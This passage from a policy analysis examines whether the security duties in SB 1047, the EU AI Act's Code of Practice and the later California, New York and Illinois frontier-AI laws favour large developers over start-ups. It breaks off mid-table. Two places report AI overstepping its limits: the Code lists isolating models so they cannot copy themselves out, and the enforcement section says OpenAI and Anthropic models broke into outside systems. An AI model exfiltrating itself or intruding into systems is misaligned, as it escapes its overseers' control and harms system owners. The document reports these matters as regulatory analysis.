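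The bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing alone cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the FLOP thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. Training the most advanced models of mid-2024 had taken about a tenth of 10^26 FLOP, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

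### How amendments narrowed the bill

The early drafts had no cost condition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version, which also covered any model that could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model on common benchmarks. That test would have been a danger to small developers, because better training methods let a later model reach the same performance with much less compute.

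| Version | Which models it covered | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | Up to 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30%; false certification was perjury |
| June 2024, after the Assembly committee | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million; or fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever it cost | As in March |
| August 2024, final | As in June, but fine-tuning also had to cost over $10 million | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat; no perjury clause |

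In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains the last round of changes to the bill on behalf of one of its sponsors. Among other things, the amendments dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care".

Under the final text, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train faced a penalty of at most $10 million for a first violation. Because this limit was a percentage of training cost, it did not favor larger developers. However, the attorney general could also seek damages, which the bill did not cap.

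Legislators softened the security duty as well. An April draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) specifically required developers to prevent the theft or inadvertent release of model weights. The Assembly committee cut those words in June, and the final text added the word "reasonable". Developers would still have had to guard the weights, since stealing them requires unauthorised access, but the law would no longer have singled out weights for protection.

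### Where the critics saw a moat

Very little of the opposition concerned security. Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents start-ups, warned of "potential regulatory moats" from the safety determination required before training and the liability attached to it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), also known as a16z, attributed the moat to the yearly certification of risks. It argued that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, and that the market would become more concentrated. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association that the Assembly committee quotes, complained that the bill treated models built on an incumbent's model less strictly than new ones, which would discourage anyone from training a new model.

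These are all arguments about competition, and some have merit, but none depends on the cost of protecting weights. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned cybersecurity once, in a list of obligations it called expensive and burdensome for start-ups, and did not estimate the expense.

Liability caused far more alarm. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young start-ups. The letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) quotes that phrase and replies that perjury requires a deliberate lie, which a mistaken prediction is not. Andreessen Horowitz argued in turn that officers would have to swear to vague judgments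 about the size of future harms, and would feel the threat whatever the legal definition. The August amendments settled the dispute by removing the perjury clause.

Objections to the shutdown duty came mostly from people who publish or use open weights. A developer cannot switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would in effect have banned publishing weights. Wiener said the duty was never meant to cover copies outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz replied in early August that the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to modified versions, not the original model. This was a correct reading of the June draft, but the final text applied the words to both.

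Start-ups also cared about open weights because many of them build products on models that Meta and others give away. They cannot afford to train their own. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes the fear that Meta would stop publishing its models to limit its liability, leaving these companies with nothing to build on. In that case, a rule that applied only to large developers would have hurt small firms too. This harm is separate from the fixed cost in the moat argument, and exempting small developers would not prevent it.

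Meta made a related complaint in its own letter to Wiener. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company accused the bill of placing "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The second phrase could apply to security too, since nobody had defined reasonable protection against advanced attackers. The security duty also affected open weights because it required protection against unsafe modification, which a developer can hardly provide once anyone can download and retrain the model. A developer planning to publish would have had to argue that the duty ended once it no longer controlled the weights, and the bill's wording left that unclear.

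Academics were divided. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). Li also ran World Labs, a start-up that had raised $230 million. The bill would have applied to World Labs only if it had spent more than two-fifths of that money on computing for a single model, or at least $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's model. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed the bill.

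### The objection to approval regimes

An approval regime requires a developer to get permission before building or releasing a product. Waiting for permission is harder on a small firm than on a large one. A small firm must keep paying for staff and rented chips and may have no other product to sell, while an incumbent has revenue from its existing models.

The early drafts of SB 1047 were somewhat like this, although developers would have certified themselves. Before training a model, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and accept the full set of duties if it could not. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it. Engine repeated the objection in August, writing that certification before training would be "guesswork at best". By then, the Assembly committee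 had agreed with the Chamber and removed the requirement.

The remaining requirements were lighter than an approval regime. The bill required a developer to write its protocol before training and prohibited it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce that prohibition, but a developer did not need a licence or an official's approval to release a model. A small developer above the thresholds would have faced legal uncertainty, which can delay investment too, but it would not have had to wait for a permit.

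### Could a developer above the thresholds afford the security?

Wiener mainly answered the moat argument by saying that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups", because only large labs spend over $100 million on training a model. The Assembly committee also denied that the bill would create exorbitant costs for start-ups that wanted to train large models. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) called its own safety policy "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. These replies imply that security would cost little compared with training, but none of the three gave a figure for it.

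The previous section's rough estimates of $9.6 million a year for the smallest SL3 team and $40 million for the smallest SL4 team give an idea of the possible cost. For a developer that has only just crossed the threshold with a $100 million training run, the SL3 team would add about 10 percent to the cost of computing and the SL4 team 40 percent, compared with 2 percent and 8 percent for the $500 million programme considered earlier. Either team would be a smaller share of the developer's whole budget, which must also cover researchers and data.

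The reply is convincing for frontier developers, but for those just above the threshold it depends on what "reasonable" meant. If courts had accepted something like SL3, a developer with $100 million for computing could probably have afforded it, and would have needed some of that security anyway to protect its investment. If they had read the reference to advanced attackers as requiring SL4, the cost could have deterred a marginal venture.

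A company that fine-tuned someone else's model was in the weakest position. It could have fallen under the bill after spending just over $10 million on computing, and an SL3 team would have nearly doubled its costs. Anthropic thought fine-tuning on this scale was rare. If so, few companies would have been affected in this way in 2024.

The bill could also have raised the cost over time, because a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its protocol was inferior to those of "developers of comparably powerful models". The protocol had to describe the developer's security, so the richest laboratories' practices would have become part of the standard for everyone else. If those laboratories had moved from SL3 to SL4, an entrant with a similar model might have had to do the same. However, the comparison was only one of several factors, and it could also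 have helped entrants by showing them how much security was enough.

### Cheaper computing and the fixed threshold

Critics doubted that the exemption for start-ups would last. Engine argued that computing gets cheaper every year, so a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will later apply to ordinary ones. Andreessen Horowitz compared the threshold to American export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include smartphones.

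This objection holds for a threshold measured only in FLOP. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million at first and that the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year.

| Years later | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Computing that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | $24 million | 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 | $12 million | 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

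If the law had used only a FLOP threshold, it would have covered a company spending $24 million on a training run after four years. SB 1047 also required a training cost of more than $100 million, so that company would have stayed exempt, and the effective threshold would have risen to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Engine also worried that regulators might lower the FLOP threshold to cover more companies. Regulators could have lowered it, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would still have been exempt. The Assembly committee saw this exemption as a possible weakness in the bill's safety provisions, because a cheap model might one day be dangerous and only new legislation could regulate it.

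Fine-tuning had no such protection until August, as Andreessen Horowitz correctly said. At the table's starting price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so the FLOP condition would have determined who was covered at first. The new $10 million floor would have begun to affect coverage after about three years, when the price had fallen to a third.

Andreessen Horowitz's two other claims about coverage were weaker. It said the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the June amendments had already limited "developer" to those who trained or fine-tuned above the thresholds. It also cited three existing models over 3 × 10^25 FLOP as evidence that coverage was spreading, but that threshold applied to the compute used to fine-tune a covered model. The threshold for training a new model was 10^26 FLOP, and Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached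 it.

The cost condition could even have favoured latecomers, which is the opposite of a moat. In a letter from the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition complained that a company which trained a model above the threshold would be regulated forever, while a competitor could train one six months later and escape regulation. At the rate in the table, a run that cost the first company $105 million would cost the second about $88 million, which is below the threshold. The coalition thought this was nonsensical, and it is hard to defend as safety policy.

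Entrants that wanted to reach the frontier would still have crossed the cost threshold, because they would have had to spend more. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, spending per model would grow nearly threefold annually, and a developer that started at $20 million and kept pace would spend about $165 million two years later. The threshold would have protected start-ups that stayed small or behind the frontier. The challengers that matter most for competition at the frontier would have had to comply, though by then they would also have had the budget of a large company.

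### What the line-up of companies suggests

Most of the largest developers did not want SB 1047, which suggests that it was not a straightforward case of regulatory capture. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said that it would deter innovation. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) lists Microsoft among the companies that sent lengthy letters about the bill. OpenAI also opposed it, but Elon Musk, who had founded the rival laboratory xAI the year before, said that California should probably pass it.

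Anthropic came closer to support than the other established laboratories. In July it declined to back the bill as written and asked for a long list of changes. It wanted companies to write their own safety protocols without the state dictating the contents, and the state to enforce little more than honesty until a catastrophe happened. It also asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, set a $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and allow the thresholds for covered models only to rise. Legislators adopted many of the changes. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill would largely exempt "smaller players" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of the latter.

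Anthropic asked for higher thresholds and less detailed rules, the opposite of what a company trying to build a moat would have preferred. Most of its requests would have helped entrants too, but one would have done so less clearly. Earlier drafts required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices and forbade them to discriminate unlawfully between customers, which could have protected small companies that depend on large suppliers. Anthropic asked legislators to delete these rules, and they did, although Calvin says that start-ups had also complained about them. The bill's central duty also resembled a policy that Anthropic had already adopted, so complying would have added less to Anthropic's costs than to those of a company starting from nothing.

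The opposition of Google, Meta and Microsoft is fairly good evidence that they did not expect to profit from the bill as a whole, since it placed nearly all its costs on them and exempted most of their smaller rivals. It is weaker evidence about the security duty, because the bill also included rules on liability, audits and shutdown. A company could oppose the bill because of the liability rules even if the security duty alone would have helped it. The opposition of start-ups and their investors also does not prove that the bill would have harmed start-ups, since Andreessen Horowitz had its own reasons to resist regulation of an industry in which it held stakes in nearly 100 companies.

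Small firms had a good deal of political influence, much as Stigler's small oil refineries did. Wiener wrote that a commitment to keep start-ups outside the bill's scope had already led to several amendments, including the $100 million condition.

### A veto for the opposite reason

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 applied only to large companies, but he did not say that it would protect them. He argued that by covering just the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system while ignoring whether a system was used in risky settings or with sensitive data.

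The veto message may not give all of Newsom's reasons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that observers also pointed to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from California's members of Congress. Still, the stated reason complicates the moat argument. A law that followed it would regulate models by their risk, regardless of training cost, and so would cover small developers that SB 1047 did not. If that law included a similar security duty, a start-up with a cheap model in a sensitive field might have to spend more on security than on the model. Exempting small developers weakens the case that a rule entrenches incumbents, but it leaves some risks uncovered. Legislators faced the same choice when they added revenue thresholds to later state laws.

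## The European Union's security duties for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, the same month California's legislature passed SB 1047. The Act's compute threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, and it has no dollar or revenue condition that exempts small companies, so a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same security duty as Google. If security rules do protect large developers from competition, the effect should be easier to see under the AI Act than under a law that exempts every company below a certain revenue.

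### A low threshold and a broad duty

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) that pose "systemic risk". As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, whether a model falls into this category depends largely on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

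According to a summary by the accounting firm EY (2025), a provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

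Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Point (d) also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). The European Commission's *Recital 115* extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's whole life cycle, so the duty can begin before anyone outside the company uses the model.

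The low threshold matters because crossing it costs only $10 million, the price of 10^25 FLOP at the starting rate in the SB 1047 example. That price is roughly consistent with the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Anthropic's chief executive said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The smallest SL3 team, at $9.6 million a year, would nearly double the cost of a $10 million run, whereas it would have added 10 percent at California's threshold.

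### What the Code of Practice asks for

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. The independent experts who led the drafting included Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047. Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the security duties.

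A provider first writes a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the provider expects given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The first two groups resemble the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. A draft of the Code required at least SL3, but the final text mentions RAND's study only as an example of guidance that providers can compare their measures with. The final text also doesn't name foreign states, though a provider with one of the world's best models would struggle to justify leaving them out.

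The provider must then put security measures in place to meet its goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, lists them all in five parts.

| Part | Examples of listed measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor login, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every copy, 256-bit encryption, restricted access to data centres |
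| Access to weights in use | Permissions checked at least every six months, limits on output, security review of software that touches the weights |
| Insiders | Background checks on people who might get access to the weights, isolation of models so that they cannot copy themselves out |
| Assurance | Frequent attacks by hired testers, rewards for outsiders who find bugs, a team that responds to alerts |

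Most of these measures are comparable to SL2 or SL3. The Code also lists hardware that protects the weights while they are in use, which RAND reserves for SL4, but requires it only "as appropriate". Unlike RAND, the Code sets no minimum size for the security team, which was the main fixed cost in the estimate for a 50-person developer. A small provider might therefore comply for well under $9.6 million a year. However, a provider without enough in-house expertise has to pay for independent security reviews.

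Providers may replace a listed measure, for example if it doesn't suit their organisation or computer systems. The substitute must achieve the same objective, and the provider must justify it in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This is a sensible compromise between prescriptive and outcome-based rules, because a start-up without a compliance department can follow the list, while one with a cheaper method can argue for it. Providers can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

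Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that neither the Act nor the guidance sets substantive standards for reducing risk, which leaves companies to decide how much is enough. This criticism fits the Security Goal, which each provider writes for itself, but it fits the list of measures less well. An entrant can keep its costs down by setting a modest goal, but it won't know whether that goal is adequate until the AI Office reviews it.

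The largest developers probably had to change less. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies were already doing voluntarily. Where the two overlap, the Code requires little of those companies beyond documentation.

### Relief for small companies stops short of security

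The Code's introduction says that small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up, should be able to comply in simplified ways. These companies can put less detail in their reports to the AI Office, and can make one board member responsible for overseeing systemic risk where a larger company would need a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with the outside evaluations that the Code requires.

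None of these concessions appears in Commitment 6 or in the list of security measures. A company with 50 employees has to meet the same security objectives as one with 50,000, and both have the same freedom to use alternatives. Simplified compliance reduces paperwork and governance costs but does not lower the cost of protecting the weights.

Many serious entrants would be too large for the concessions anyway. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The Commission's 2025 definition of a small mid-cap raises these limits to 750 employees, €150 million and €129 million. If a developer owns its training cluster, the value of the chips alone could put it over both balance-sheet limits, but it would still qualify if its turnover and staff were small enough.

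### An exemption that moves with open models

Commitment 6 has a more useful exemption, which applies regardless of company size. It covers any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning seems to be that a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

The exemption works as a moving threshold that rises each time someone publishes the weights of a better model. If the best downloadable model is six months behind the most advanced model, a developer that is nine months behind is exempt, however much it spent on training. The exemption also offsets much of the harm from the low compute threshold, because a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP is now unlikely to beat the best downloadable models. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a year before the Commission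 published the Code.

However, a follower cannot control this threshold. Suppose the companies that publish the best open models stop doing so while everyone else keeps improving. After four months, the best downloadable model is ten months behind the leader, and the developer that is nine months behind has to comply, even though it was also nine months behind before. To be ready, it would have had to plan for security it might never have needed.

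The Code also doesn't define "inferior". A model could be worse than its free rivals at most tasks but better at finding software vulnerabilities, an ability that makes theft dangerous. The Code's test for whether a new model is as safe as an older one covers both general capabilities and those relevant to each risk, but the Code gives no such test for the security exemption. A small company that relies on the exemption therefore takes a legal risk.

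The exemption doesn't cancel Article 55, because a voluntary code cannot change the Act. Article 55 still requires "adequate" protection, but this shouldn't be very expensive for a model that few people have reason to steal. The exemption doesn't help an entrant that overtakes the open models and starts to challenge the leaders.

### Mistral as a test case

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, is an example of a smaller developer the Act covers. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and training Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25. Both figures are imprecise. Epoch AI based the second partly on benchmark scores, and its estimates from such scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Mistral Large 2 just below the threshold.

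Mistral's latest large model is probably above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, published in October 2026, Mistral said that it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, but it did not give the total computation. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. If training used 35 percent of that capacity, a common figure, the cluster would have passed the threshold in about five weeks.

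It is less clear whether Commitment 6 applied to Mistral Large 4 before its release. Mistral describes the model as competitive with the strongest open models in the world, which does not rule out that one of them is better. But it also claims that the model leads all open models in cybersecurity, finance and law. That claim would make it hard for Mistral to persuade the AI Office that the model is inferior to one that anyone can download.

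For models with published weights, the duty under Commitment 6 soon ends, because it applies only until the provider makes the weights available for download, after which they can no longer be stolen. Mistral opened a public preview of its latest model on 6 October and promised the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (Euronews, 2026) reported their release on 29 October. The company still needs a security programme if its next model, already in training, may surpass every freely available model.

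A developer like this has less commercial reason to guard its weights than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because it plans to give them away. A larger share of its security spending may therefore be due to the law. But Mistral sells to banks, manufacturers and governments, which are likely to ask for good security even if the law doesn't require it.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what Commitment 6 costs a provider. As a rough guide, if Mistral's chips cost $40,000 each (an assumed round number), the 3,800 in its cluster cost $152 million. An SL3 team at $9.6 million a year would be about 6 percent of that. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, so this expense would be noticeable but is unlikely to decide whether the company stays in the market. It would be a much greater burden for a newcomer with a tenth of Mistral's money.

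Mistral has complained about the Act, though not specifically about weight security. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of European business leaders in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, including its rules for general-purpose models. Mistral still signed the Code later that month, presumably because following an agreed text seemed easier than proving compliance some other way.

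Two larger companies did not sign the whole Code. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Refusing does not exempt either company from Article 55. Meta's refusal, like its opposition to SB 1047, is only weak evidence about the security rules, because its objections concerned the whole Code. xAI's choice suggests that it found the security commitments easier to accept than the rest.

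### How many developers the threshold covers

Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, made by twelve developers, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The twelve include Google, Meta, Nvidia and Huawei, but also Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu. The newest models in the count date from mid-2025, so the number must now be higher. Some of these developers may not offer their models in Europe, in which case the Act doesn't apply to them.

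In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the Code said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety and security chapter. They warned that the fixed threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Engine foresaw this problem in California, and the Act has no dollar condition to prevent it.

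Raising the threshold would help small developers more than any of the Code's paperwork concessions. As of September 2026 it was still 10^25 FLOP, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26, and notes that the Act allows updates to the threshold but has no formula for updating it automatically. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 exceed 10^26. Mistral's cluster would need nearly a year to reach that level.

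### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, which began on 2 August 2026, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

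The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. More than thirty providers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), though some of the requests concerned copyright and transparency. Answering the requests takes staff time, which is a mostly fixed cost.

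So far the Commission has paid most attention to the largest companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that after OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during the summer, the Commission asked both companies how they had changed their security and safety practices. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which says that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for full enforcement and argues that it would benefit European companies, the opposite of what the moat argument predicts. Economists have measured the General Data Protection Regulation's effect on competition, but enforcement of these duties is too recent for anyone to have done the same.

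The maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for small providers than for large ones. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is 30 percent of turnover for a company with €50 million in sales. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay the maximum, but its investors still have to consider the possibility. SB 1047's civil penalties, by contrast, would have depended on what the developer spent on training.

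## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states use a developer's revenue to help determine who must comply with their AI laws, which the EU's AI Act does not do. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a much narrower bill by the same senator, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 replaced the act's text with one close to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed later in 2026 with SB 315. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same design, according to CSIS.

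### A promise that the developer writes itself

Each law requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the developer manages the risk of a catastrophe. One of the ten topics the framework must cover is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or theft by insiders or outsiders. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs only in requiring developers to describe their practices "in detail".

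None of the three laws sets a standard for those practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that committed to RAND's SL2 would seem to satisfy the clause just as well as one that committed to SL4. In all three states, a developer violates the law if it breaks its own commitments.

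A developer therefore has a legal reason to promise little. It can weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It can redact details that would help an attacker, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. These allowances are sensible, but they mean outsiders may learn little about how well a developer guards its weights.

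The lack of a set standard keeps compliance costs down for new entrants. A company that has just crossed the thresholds can document the security it already has. SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer's protocol with those of developers of similar models, but the new laws have no such test. They require a developer's framework to address industry best practices, but the developer could presumably meet that requirement by explaining why it does not follow a particular practice.

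The clause covers only "unreleased" weights, so it stops applying once a developer publishes them. This also removes the conflict with open models that troubled SB 1047's critics.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but the theft or alteration of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an entire model, the developer would not have to report it under that part of the definition until the copy had hurt someone.

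### Thresholds, exemptions and penalties

The full set of duties applies only to developers that meet two conditions. The developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

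A developer that meets only the first condition has much lighter duties. For each new model, it publishes a short report giving its website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois require it to protect whistleblowers. It does not have to publish anything about security. The main penalty clause in each law names only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that skipped its report would apparently face no fine.

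| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at accredited colleges in the state | None |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
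| Contribution to the state's costs | None | Pro rata share | Pro rata share |

New York also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. California has no university exemption, but few academic groups could pay for 10^26 FLOP. The revenue condition might not help one that did, because large research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. It is unclear whether a court would treat that income as "gross revenues". Illinois's definition of a "person" probably excludes public universities.

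The audit that Illinois requires is the most expensive of these additions for a company near the revenue threshold. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and assesses its internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Auditing a company with $600 million in revenue is unlikely to cost much less than auditing one with $6 billion, so most of the cost is fixed. California's legislators dropped a similar requirement, planned for 2030, after opposition to the bill.

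The penalties are flat amounts too. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion, though it is small for both. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, without specifying how to divide it. If a state divided $5 million equally among ten companies, each would pay $500,000 regardless of size.

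### What a revenue threshold solves, and what it misses

A revenue threshold limits the share of a developer's revenue that a fixed cost can take. With the threshold at $500 million, even if the framework clause somehow forced a developer to hire the smallest SL3 team, at an estimated $9.6 million a year, the cost would be less than 2 percent of revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, where the same team could have cost a developer nearly 10 percent. Legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns, and wrote into the law that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

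The argument over New York's bill was much like the one in California. The business news site PYMNTS reports that IBM and Meta said the bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers, and that its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, replied that it would apply only to companies spending at least $100 million to train frontier models. The amended law replaced that kind of spending test with the revenue threshold, which should have met the objection if IBM and Meta were worried about small developers.

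A revenue threshold is a weak test because revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with no product on sale could raise $2 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models. Its weights would be as useful to a thief as Google's. SB 1047 would have covered this laboratory because of what it spent on training, but under the three state laws it would owe only the short report and the other light duties. An SL3 team would cost it less than half a percent of the money it had raised, so the exemption would spare it an expense it could easily afford.

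The exemption also lasts through the year in which a company first passes the revenue threshold, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A laboratory that launched its first product in January 2027 and sold $5 billion worth by December would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. By contrast, a carmaker with $20 billion in sales would have to meet all the requirements for large developers as soon as it started training its first frontier model. Although new to AI, it would have little need for protection from compliance costs.

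California's legislators acknowledged this gap, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related criticism of SB 1047, that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that reach dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. A revenue threshold adds to this problem by also excluding start-ups above the compute threshold, though it makes no difference to those already below it.

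From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must aim for a definition of large developers that covers "well-resourced" ones, which could include a company that relies on investors' money. A threshold based on funds raised or training costs would cover the $2 billion laboratory but exempt one with little money. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on how to define the models that AI rules should cover, also discusses capability benchmarks. These come closer to measuring danger, but a developer does not know its model's score before training it. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them.

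### The cost of crossing the line

Economists call a threshold a "notch" if crossing it brings the whole cost of a rule at once. The $500 million threshold is a notch because a developer that grows from $500 million to $501 million goes from having almost no obligations to having all of them.

A hypothetical developer has $490 million in revenue and has already trained a frontier model. The full duties would cost it $10 million a year, and each extra dollar of sales would bring in 40 cents of profit. Both the cost and the profit rate are invented. The table shows how much more profit the developer would make than it does now, first with the notch and then with duties that phase in evenly between $500 million and $1 billion in revenue.

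| Revenue | Extra profit with no duty | With a $10 million notch | With a phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $490 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $500 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
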